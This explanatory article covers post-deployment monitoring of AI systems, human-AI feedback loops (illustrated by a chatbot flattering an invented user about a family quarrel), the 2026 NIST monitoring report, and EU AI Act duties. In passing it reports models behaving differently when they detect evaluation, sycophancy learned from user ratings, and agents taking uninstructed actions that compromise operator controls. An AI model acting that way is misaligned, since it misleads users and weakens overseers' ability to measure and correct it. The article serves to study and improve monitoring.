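# Post-deployment monitoring of AI systems and the role of human feedback loops

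## Monitoring after release and the kinds of feedback loop

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system once people have begun to use it for real work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any type of measurement, continuous or not, made after a system enters at least partial working operation. This includes measurements made during a pilot in one hospital ward, or a user survey that a company repeats every quarter.

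Developers also test systems before release, usually in controlled settings with questions they chose themselves. Rao and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs and no test set covers the variety of real conversations. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

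Another reason to monitor AI systems after release is that their use creates feedback loops. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change something that later changes its inputs, training or assessment.

### What monitoring is and what it is not

Pre-release evaluation informs the decision whether to release a system, while monitoring informs later decisions about whether to keep it running, repair it or withdraw it. Both can use the same tests. A provider (the body that supplies the system) that reran its old benchmark on the live model every week would be monitoring it, but would learn nothing about the people using it.

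An audit checks an organisation's claims against a stated criterion, before or after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) sort auditors by access in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Internal teams can inspect the model and its training, trusted third parties typically get part of that access, and outside researchers mostly see only inputs and outputs. An audit's result can depend on the criterion chosen. When the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, it found racial disparities in the rate of false alarms. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different notion of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. Monitoring can begin before anyone has settled such a dispute, because monitors can track both false alarm rates and calibration.

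Incident reporting means giving someone else an account of a particular harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) places monitoring before reporting and calls for data complete enough to trace the system states, inputs and outputs that led to the incident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists post-market monitoring (the EU AI Act's term) and serious-incident reporting as separate duties under European law. Incident reports alone rarely yield a rate, since forty reports of bad advice might come from four hundred conversations or from forty million. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) therefore separates incident databases from schemes that pool individuals' reports to evaluate a system.

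Software engineers were checking whether services respond, and how fast, long before chatbots existed. NIST classes these checks as "operational" monitoring, one of its six categories. They are necessary, but a chatbot that responds quickly and has no outages will pass them even if its advice is terrible.

### How a chat model learns and what a running service records

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the training process scores the model's responses to a prompt and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

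That score is the reward signal. In practice it combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for being liked, while a flattering answer to the same question scores 0.6 and 0.95. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on liking, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.67. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.775 to 0.70, so training can produce flattery even if nobody intends it.

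Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting what they wrote, so a test that only counts agreement with false claims would miss it.

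A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed between updates, but the service around the model continually produces data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups the data used for monitoring into data on how others integrate and use the model, data on use inside particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents.

Logs are plentiful, but they record only what each party wrote, not what the user did afterwards. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's chatbot, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to count but come only from users who choose to give them. One participant in NIST's workshops expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer. Complaints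 depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a user who enjoyed being flattered has little reason to complain. Outcomes, such as whether a loan defaulted or a friendship survived, would often be the best evidence, but they arrive late and frequently never reach the provider.

Providers also generate data deliberately through A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a system and compare the results. With enough users, randomisation makes it unlikely that a difference in ratings is due to which users got which version. It does not ensure that ratings are the right measure, and a week-long test cannot detect an effect that takes months to appear.

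### One quarrel, five loops

Suppose that Dana, an invented user, skipped her brother's birthday dinner after an argument about money. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong.

Suppose Dana asks a model about a quarrel with her brother and gets a balanced answer. She objects that he always does this and adds three more examples of his selfishness, and the second answer sides with her. In this conversation loop, earlier turns or stored memory shape later answers by changing the model's input, not the model itself. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. This correlation doesn't establish that pushback causes sycophancy, because the quarrels people argue about may be harder to judge.

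A chatbot's memory can carry a feedback loop from one conversation into later ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people. It found the largest increases in overly agreeable answers when models received a memory profile of the user, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with artificial context that came from no user, so knowledge of the person cannot be the whole explanation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) traces much of the problem to the step that extracts memories from past chats. One remedy it proposes is to store the assistant's turns as well. In Dana's case, a note reading "brother is selfish about money" would keep her accusation but leave out the chatbot's original reservations.

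With the memory switched off, Dana still leaves the conversation surer of herself, and the next time she describes the quarrel she omits the part where she shouted. She has also come to expect support, and approves of answers that supply it. This is a user loop because the change is in Dana. Cheng and colleagues tested the first step in an experiment. After a single live chat about a real conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better.

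In a training loop, user feedback changes the model's parameters. For example, a provider may pool thumbs-up ratings from millions of users and use them in the reward signal for the next version. If those users tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the next version can become slightly more agreeable, including for people who have never rated a response. This can happen even if users' preferences stay the same.

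The outcome loop runs through events outside the chat. The chatbot advised Dana to wait for her brother to apologise because it predicted he was unlikely to make peace soon. She waits, he takes offence at the silence, and a month later they are not speaking. If the provider then asks users how things turned out, and uses the replies to assess or retrain the system, the rift will look like evidence that the prediction was sound. The advice changed the outcome, though it may not have changed the model or even Dana's opinion of her brother. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in lending, where charging risky applicants more interest makes them more likely to default. The paper adds that there is no loop unless someone reuses the outcome. Chatbot providers seldom learn how a quarrel ended, so for them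 this loop is often open, but the harm to Dana is the same whether or not it closes.

Finally, a reviewer at the provider reads the conversation Dana shared when she pressed the button and sees that the model dropped its first answer for no good reason. The reviewer turns it into a test case that the next version has to pass. This is the evaluation loop, in which findings from use change the tests run before the next release. The model in service stays the same until the provider replaces it.

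Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops differently because they had lending, hiring and policing in mind. They sort loops by the part of the decision process that a decision feeds back into: who turns up, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, what data the model learns from, or what outcome follows. The first kind matters for chatbots too. If a user who finds a chatbot's flattery tiresome stops using it, that user's ratings are lost, and the remaining ratings look more favourable to flattery.

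Several loops usually run at once. Dana's quarrel could set off all five, with the conversation loop running within minutes and the outcome loop over months. A monitoring scheme built for one speed will tend to miss the loops that run faster or slower.

### Why a loop is not ordinary drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its performance, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Much of it has nothing to do with the system. For example, family quarrels presumably increase around holidays. In a feedback loop, by contrast, the system helps cause the change.

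Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review the mathematics of this. Write θ for the model's parameters, z for a case together with its correct answer, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on that case. A test on a fixed dataset estimates the average error over cases drawn from D₀, the distribution of cases at the time somebody collected them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_0}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

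What matters in use is the error over the cases that arise once this particular model is running, known as the performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

D now depends on θ. A dataset collected before release cannot be a sample from D(θ), because the model has not yet affected the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot misjudges 5% of quarrels when the user gives a balanced account and 30% when the account is one-sided. Before release, one account in five is one-sided, so the overall error is 10%. After a year of supportive answers, three in five are one-sided, and the error in live use is 20%. The provider reruns its old test file and still gets 10%, because neither the file nor the model has changed.

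In this case, only the mix of inputs changed. The correct answer can also change. For example, an apology that would have ended the quarrel in March may achieve nothing in June, after three months of silence that the chatbot recommended.

Fresh samples of live conversations would reveal the rise to 20%, but not its cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift. Their method adapts the A/B test. For a portion of incoming cases, they replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, which they reverse at set intervals. If cases of some type become more common when the system labels them one way, and the effect reverses when the labels do, the predictions are driving the change. In simulated data, the method raised false alarms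 in 0 to 20% of runs, and it grew weaker as the researchers left more cases to the ordinary model. The drawback is that some people receive an answer chosen for the experiment, which may be tolerable in a spam filter but is much harder to defend in a hospital.

### Reinforcing and self-correcting loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a deviation and a self-correcting loop shrinks it. Suppose the chatbot sides with the user in 4 more quarrels per hundred than a fair judge would, and follow that excess through three rounds of retraining:

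- Reinforcing (users reward the flattery, and each round adds half of the current excess): 4, 6, 9, 13.5.
- Self-correcting (reviewers mark the flattery down, and each round removes half of it): 4, 2, 1, 0.5.

Engineers call reinforcing loops positive feedback and correcting loops negative feedback, which is confusing because other writers use the same words for good and bad results. Pagan and colleagues also warn against assuming that reinforcing loops always grow without limit and correcting loops always settle. The excess in the example must level off somewhere, because the chatbot can side with users in at most 100% of quarrels. A correction can also overshoot. If each round subtracted two and a half times the current excess, the sequence would run 4, −6, 9, and the chatbot would swing between flattery and harshness.

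A feedback loop can settle into a stable state that is still harmful. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform with 1,000 users recommended an item that interested one group more than the other, and users who received no recommendation left. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 and stayed at about that level. Fybish and Susnjak point out more generally that a provider can retrain on fresh data until the model stops changing and still end up with a poor model, in the extreme case the one with the highest performative risk.

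Feedback also does a lot of good, which a provider would lose by cutting every loop. OpenAI describes thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Early use and user feedback also revealed that one of its updates was overly flattering, after the update had passed OpenAI's own tests. Feedback can correct errors as well as reveal them. Another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations began with a recommender that systematically underestimated one group's interest in an item. As the system recorded what those users clicked on, its estimates improved, and by 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared.

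## The 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems

In March 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues on what people find difficult about monitoring AI systems. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit that has since changed its name. In its web announcement, *New Report*, NIST calls documenting these difficulties the report's primary contribution and invites comments on how the agency could help.

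The report sorts the difficulties into gaps (areas that have had too little attention), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions (unsettled matters), and acknowledges that these categories overlap. For instance, detecting deceptive behaviour by a model is listed as a barrier in the report and as a gap on the web page. The report contains no requirements. Federal agencies' continuous-monitoring requirements come from a 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office, which the report mentions in a footnote.

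NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is also voluntary, but it lists outcomes that an organisation can check itself against. Under its "Measure" function, the organisation monitors how the system behaves in production. It also gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against the system's outcomes, and builds their reports into its evaluation metrics. The "Manage" function adds a post-deployment monitoring plan, which covers input from users, overriding the system, responding to incidents and taking the system out of service.

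The framework leaves the sampling rate, the error threshold and the choice of method to the organisation. More than two years later, practitioners told NIST that they still had no agreed way to make those choices. One complained of a lack of standards to monitor against. The framework also treats users' feedback as information about the system. If the system has already changed what users ask for or approve of, their feedback is no longer independent of the system. The 2026 report raises this problem only briefly.

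### How NIST collected the evidence

CAISI began in April 2025 with five papers that its experts recommended. Staff followed the references and searched the web until they had 23 papers, then drafted a set of monitoring categories. Separately, they asked three language models to produce a taxonomy from the abstracts, in a prompt suggesting that about six categories should be enough. The final report has six categories, so the number is weak evidence of how the field divides.

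Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025. The federal workshop had 33 attendees, one for outside experts had 26, and one for the NIST AI Consortium had 157. These add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues give a total of "over 250" without explaining the difference. Nobody recorded the sessions. Staff worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents, so the anonymous quotations in the report are only near-verbatim.

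At the large workshop, attendees proposed their own categories before they saw NIST's draft, which made them less likely to simply repeat it. Two reviewers then sorted every workshop statement by theme. Reviewers used the same categories for excerpts from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers. The report doesn't give a figure for how often the two reviewers agreed, which matters because its authors say the categories overlap.

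This method can show that someone faces a difficulty, but not how common or serious it is. The only evidence for the gap on unused telemetry, for example, is one quoted remark. The review also covered only papers released by June 2025, so it missed Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiment on sycophancy.

### The six categories

A hypothetical city housing office runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent support. The table gives one invented example of what the office could measure in each of NIST's categories.

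| Category | What NIST means by it | What the housing office could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of 200 sampled answers a month that a housing officer marks correct |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Minutes of downtime a week |
| Human factors | Whether people get high-quality, transparent interactions | Share of tenants who can say correctly, after a chat, whether they qualify |
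| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Share of known malicious prompts that extract another tenant's data |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of stored chats that the office deletes by the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wider effects promote human flourishing | Change in the share of eligible tenants who receive support, by district |

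The office could do well on one row and badly on another. For example, a correct answer full of legal terms counts as a success for functionality, but doesn't help the tenant understand.

Each category has its own difficulties. Measuring functionality requires correct answers for comparison, and Rao and colleagues note that in live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. It also requires a baseline, since a score of 88% in June is hard to interpret if nobody measured the system at launch. In operational monitoring, logs may be spread across many machines. The only barrier specific to security is that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

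On compliance, one attendee said that many organisations do not check whether people who modify a model are using it for prohibited purposes. Large-scale impacts are difficult to monitor because the harm can be spread too thinly for any incident report to capture. If poor advice costs each of 20,000 tenants 5 dollars a month, nobody may complain, even though together they lose 100,000 dollars a month. Developers also can't withdraw models whose parameters anyone can download.

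### Obstacles common to every category

Many attendees did not know which methods to trust. They asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and what an organisation should do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Metrics designed for one use often do not work for another, which makes shared tools hard to build. Monitoring can also invade privacy, because timestamps and a record of actions may be enough to identify somebody even if a log contains no names.

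Visibility is a problem because no single organisation sees the whole system. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know what the housing office uses it for, while the office sees the chats but not the training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Privacy commitments to business customers can prevent a developer from seeing logs, and employees who use personal accounts at work leave their employer with no logs.

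Systems also change while people are measuring them. A vendor may add a feature to a product already in use, so last month's baseline describes a different system. Human reviewers cannot keep up with a fast-growing service. Organisations can use another language model to judge the outputs, but attendees were unsure how its judgements should fit with those of people.

Incentives often work against monitoring. Attendees said customers have to be willing to pay for it, and companies have little reason to report their own incidents. They also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target, and the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. Both problems would remain even if incentives were better. Thumbs-up ratings are vulnerable to both, since they are easy to collect and a provider may train its model to earn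 them.

Monitoring also costs money, especially when an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) works on a long task. One paper the authors cite predicts a "monitorability tax", under which developers accept slightly weaker models or more expensive computation so they can still oversee their agents. Qualified staff are also hard to find. Field studies are an obvious way to learn how users change, but delays add to their cost. One attendee described waiting months for permission to run studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules.

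Attendees raised open questions about who should monitor, who should fix the problems monitors find, and how outside evaluators could do more than one-off tests. They also did not agree on how often to measure, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

### Three meanings of "feedback loop"

The report lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" first among its human-factors gaps, and NIST's web page lists it first among all the gaps. The report discusses this gap in one paragraph, in which the meaning of "human-AI feedback loops" shifts.

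In the NIST report, attendees wanted more attention to the loop between a "human layer" and a "system layer", in which people and systems affect each other. This is a user loop, or a conversation loop if it happens within one chat. Another attendee asked how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning, which is a training loop. The report also includes a proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to compare evaluations from before and after release, which is an evaluation loop.

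The speaker who asked about fine-tuning wanted help running a feedback loop, while the one who mentioned the human layer was warning that people were neglecting one. A provider could read the paragraph as encouragement to train on more ratings, or as a reason to be careful about doing so.

Monitoring a user loop means following the same people over time, because the average across users can change even if no individual does. Suppose that requests for reassurance make up 20% of the messages to a chatbot in January and 32% in June. The chatbot may have made its users more dependent, or the users who sought reassurance less often may have left. For example, if half the users always sought reassurance in 8% of their messages and the other half in 32%, and everyone sends the same number of messages, the average rises from 20% to 32% when the first half leaves. With records that follow individuals,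 the provider could tell which happened. To show that the chatbot caused a real change, the provider would also need a comparison group with a different version or no chatbot, since people's habits change for other reasons.

A training loop changes the model, so the provider has to compare model versions. It can run the same 500 prompts on the versions from before and after retraining, several times each because outputs vary. Suppose the old version endorses a user's mistaken claim in 6% of its answers and the new one in 11%. A shift in users' questions cannot explain the difference, because both versions received the same prompts. A record of which ratings entered the reward signal, and with what weight, would help the provider find the cause. The average user rating would not reveal the problem, because it may rise whether the answers have become better or just more flattering.

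This comparison of versions would miss a user loop completely, just as rerunning an old test file does.

In an evaluation loop, the provider needs to measure the same thing in live use as it did before release. Suppose the housing office expected 2% of answers to be wrong, based on its tests, and reviewers find 7% in live chats. Either the test questions were unrepresentative or the reviewers marked more strictly, and the office has to find out which happened before it rewrites the test.

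The paragraph leaves out the outcome loop, perhaps because the report is mainly about generative AI, where providers seldom learn of outcomes.

The report also discusses feedback loops elsewhere, under other names. In the section on drift, an attendee asked what happens to drift monitoring when an organisation acts on its monitors more quickly. Suppose a system's error rate would rise by 2 percentage points a month, but the provider's monthly repairs lower it by the same amount. The measured error rate stays flat, so a manager might conclude that the system is stable and cancel the repairs. To see the underlying trend, the provider has to log its repairs or leave a small part of the service unrepaired for comparison. The second option is acceptable only where errors do little harm.

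### The other human-factors gaps

One attendee used the term "interpretive drift" for the way users change their behaviour through using a system, and asked how to document it. For example, a tenant who has found the housing chatbot reliable may stop noticing its caveats and begin to read "you may qualify" as "you qualify", even though the chatbot's wording hasn't changed. The office could detect this by asking tenants what an answer means after their first chat and again after their tenth.

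This is a user loop too, but Rao and colleagues list it under a separate gap, on user interaction and behaviour. They also put sycophancy there, as an example of a harmful design pattern. The definition they cite covers only answers that match a user's beliefs instead of the truth, so it excludes flattery that involves no false claim.

Usage logs contain people's requests but rarely their reasons. A tenant who asks for a landlord's home address may want to serve a legal notice or may have a grudge. Even Anthropic's Clio, a tool for analysing conversations in bulk, cannot show for certain what a user intended.

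Providers often do not know who their users are, either. An attendee pointed out that the stakes are different when the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. An overall average can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 2% of users are children, and the system gives harmful answers to 20% of their questions but only 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 1.4% (assuming everyone asks equally often). Detecting this problem means recording something about users' ages, which may conflict with their privacy. The report calls for ways to learn such characteristics without collecting identifying information, but does not describe one.

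Telemetry, the data that software automatically sends back about its use, could supply some of the missing information. A provider could count how often people rephrase a question, abandon a chat or copy an answer, without asking them to do anything. But these counts are ambiguous, because a tenant who leaves after one reply may have found the answer or given up.

If unhappy users are more likely to answer surveys, the results are skewed, and the skew can change over time. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are unhappy. If 20% of the unhappy users answer a survey and 2% of the others do, the office receives 100 unhappy replies and 190 happy ones. Unhappy users are 5% of all users but send 34% of the replies. If the office then makes the survey easier and the response rate among happy users doubles, the unhappy share of replies falls to 21%, so satisfaction appears to have improved even though nobody's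 opinion has changed.

### Do practitioners care more about human factors than researchers do?

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security received more attention in the literature. Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that human-factors monitoring may therefore be underexplored. The way they gathered the evidence gives several reasons for this caution.

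For the workshops, the authors counted statements, but for the literature they counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt. An attendee who mentioned users' trust four times could add four to the workshop count, while a paper devoted to trust would add only one to the literature count. A few talkative attendees could therefore produce much of the difference between the two counts.

NIST also sought different information from the workshops and the papers. Organisers asked workshop attendees to name gaps and barriers, so they talked about what was missing. Papers qualified for the review if they contained a real case of monitoring or advanced the science of measurement, so they were more likely to show what researchers had managed to do. A difference between the two sources is still some evidence of unmet demand, but it isn't evidence that practitioners and researchers disagree, especially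 as about 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers.

The choice of papers matters even more, because searches for "AI post-deployment monitoring" will miss studies of trust and reliance that do not use those words. Following references backwards from five starting papers tends to lead to older work from the same research community. The report quotes a warning that useful research may exist under a different name. When it calls a topic "underexplored", that may partly reflect which 87 papers were selected.

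The roles that NIST counted at the large workshop included hosting companies, deployers, evaluators and academics, but not ordinary users or people affected by a system's decisions. The professionals' accounts of what they did not know about users are good evidence that they lack the measurements they want, but much weaker evidence about which effects on users are most important.

### What NIST has published since

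By the end of September 2026, the Trump administration had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Morales reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. NIST's documents from that autumn therefore refer to "SI". The new term does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

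NIST had already made a separate case for continuous monitoring in June 2026, before the change of name. That case rests on a proof that Vassilev, a NIST scientist, published as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). Vassilev proves that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a model from producing prohibited content, can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that a finite set of axioms cannot yield a complete and consistent mathematics. Adding axioms to deal with the problem only produces new cases of it.

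A provider therefore cannot secure a model once and then leave it alone. NIST describes Vassilev's alternative, in which testers keep looking for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not provide a way to find prompts that get past the guardrails, or indicate how often users will run into one.

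This process is a kind of evaluation loop, since each attack testers discover can become a test for the next version. But it depends on someone trying to break the system. A team searching for malicious prompts would have no reason to examine a thumbs-up on a flattering answer, because the person who gave it is not attacking the system. The proof also does not address whether months of ordinary use change what people believe or ask.

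In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers. gHale noted in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) that unreleased models are a particular concern. The practices range from preparation to public reporting, and two of them cover monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work.

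The report's central term is "control incident", defined as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An unauthorised financial transaction would be one example. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident. The recommendation closest to user feedback is to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. These channels could bring in useful reports about rogue agents, but they would not measure how users change.

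The third line of work began with a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. According to the workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the agency planned to begin with two workstreams. One would update its guidance on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among the areas for future work.

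None of this work fills the gap on feedback loops that NIST identified in March. Suppose a provider retrains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot then sides with users in a few more of every hundred quarrels. The October definition would not cover this change, because no agent has taken an unauthorised action. The change might count as a malfunction in the work that followed the May workshop, but someone would first have to notice it, and pleased users are unlikely to report anything. NIST's future work on monitoring could cover such cases if it includes comparisons of model versions and studies that follow the same users over time.

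## What the EU AI Act requires after release

NIST's guidance on monitoring is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will legally require some providers to monitor their systems. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Providers of ordinary chatbots mainly have to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine. An estimate from the drafting of the Act, which the European Commission repeats in its published answers, was that 85% of AI systems would fall under no duties.

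The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed the rules on monitoring plans and postponed most of the high-risk duties, so many older guides to the Act are out of date.

### What the provider has to monitor

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Monitoring covers everything the provider does to collect and review experience from the AI system's use, so that it can spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

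The provider must collect data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, rather than wait for complaints. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers.

The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The section also includes the Act's rule on feedback loops, so the provider must monitor compliance with that too. Effects that no requirement covers, such as people becoming discouraged and no longer applying for jobs, can go unmeasured.

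The AI Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider decides what that purpose is. If a hiring tool's stated purpose is to predict which applicants a recruiter will shortlist, a tool that reproduces a prejudiced recruiter's choices performs well under this definition.

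The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation, the file that demonstrates the system's compliance. Article 11 requires this file before release, so the provider has to write the plan before anyone has used the system in practice.

As part of risk management, Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to use monitoring data collected after release to evaluate risks that it did not identify at the start. This makes an evaluation loop a legal requirement, but the drafting is a little loose. The next step requires measures against the risks that the provider identified in its first analysis, and does not mention those that monitoring revealed later. The sensible reading is that a newly discovered risk becomes a known one when the provider repeats the analysis, which Article 9 requires it to do throughout the system's life.

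### Which feedback loops Article 15(4) covers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act defines feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must design it to eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible. The provider must also take appropriate measures to mitigate any loops that remain.

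This narrow definition requires a biased output, but the Act does not define bias. The definition clearly covers a tool that favours one group of applicants, but it might not cover one that flatters everyone equally.

"Input" is also ambiguous. Elsewhere the Act distinguishes input data, from which a system produces an output, from training data, which set its parameters. If "input" in Article 15(4) meant only input data, the rule would not cover the most obvious loop in a system that keeps learning, in which its outputs influence its training data. A broader reading therefore makes more sense, but the wording is not conclusive.

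The Act also does not define "continue to learn", so a provider that freezes its model and retrains it every quarter might argue that each version is a finished product that does not learn. But if the provider planned the retraining in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements), it can hardly deny that it meant the system to keep learning. If it did not plan the retraining and a new version affects compliance, the change is a "substantial modification" and may require a new assessment. The remaining gap is unplanned retraining that the provider judges to have no effect on compliance.

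The table applies the wording to each kind of loop.

| Loop | Covered in a high-risk system if | Left out if |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | The provider retrains the system on data that its own biased outputs shaped | The retraining data owe nothing to biased outputs |
| Conversation loop | Storing memories counts as learning, which is unsettled | Earlier turns shape later answers but the system learns nothing |
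| User loop | The system keeps learning, and its biased outputs change what people ask or approve | A fixed model changes its users |
| Outcome loop | The system keeps learning, and its biased outputs change the outcomes it learns from | A fixed model changes the outcomes |
| Evaluation loop | Never | Always (Articles 9 and 72 deal with it) |

The rule therefore applies only when the model's parameters change after release. It would not apply to a lender that never retrains its model, even if the lender's interest charges push borrowers into default.

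Other provisions cover some cases that this one does not. Article 15(4) also requires every high-risk system, whether or not it learns, to be as resilient as possible to errors from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Neither provision specifies a measurement for detecting feedback loops.

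### Deployers and serious incidents

Deployers see things that the provider can't, such as whether a recruiter overrules an AI tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. They must also assign trained people to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and representative.

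If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short when feedback arrives slowly. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee performs well, and by then it may have deleted the record of how the system scored that person.

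These duties don't apply to people who use AI privately. Dana, who asked a chatbot about her brother, is not a deployer under the Act.

When something goes badly wrong, the provider has to report it. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
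- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or reasonably may have done so. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete. Most providers report to a national authority, but under the 2026 amendment many of those that build a system on their own general-purpose model report to the EU's AI Office.

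A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, and immediately. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty. The European Commission published draft guidance on this in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). According to the law firm Freshfields, the deployer takes over after 24 hours without an answer.

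After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This protection is incomplete for a system that keeps learning, because routine retraining is not part of an investigation. A tool that retrains every night could replace the version that caused the harm before anyone has examined it. The provider can avoid this by saving a copy of each version.

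These deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of an incident, so they work poorly with slow feedback loops. If harm is spread thinly over thousands of decisions, people may never recognize it as an incident.

### What changed in July 2026

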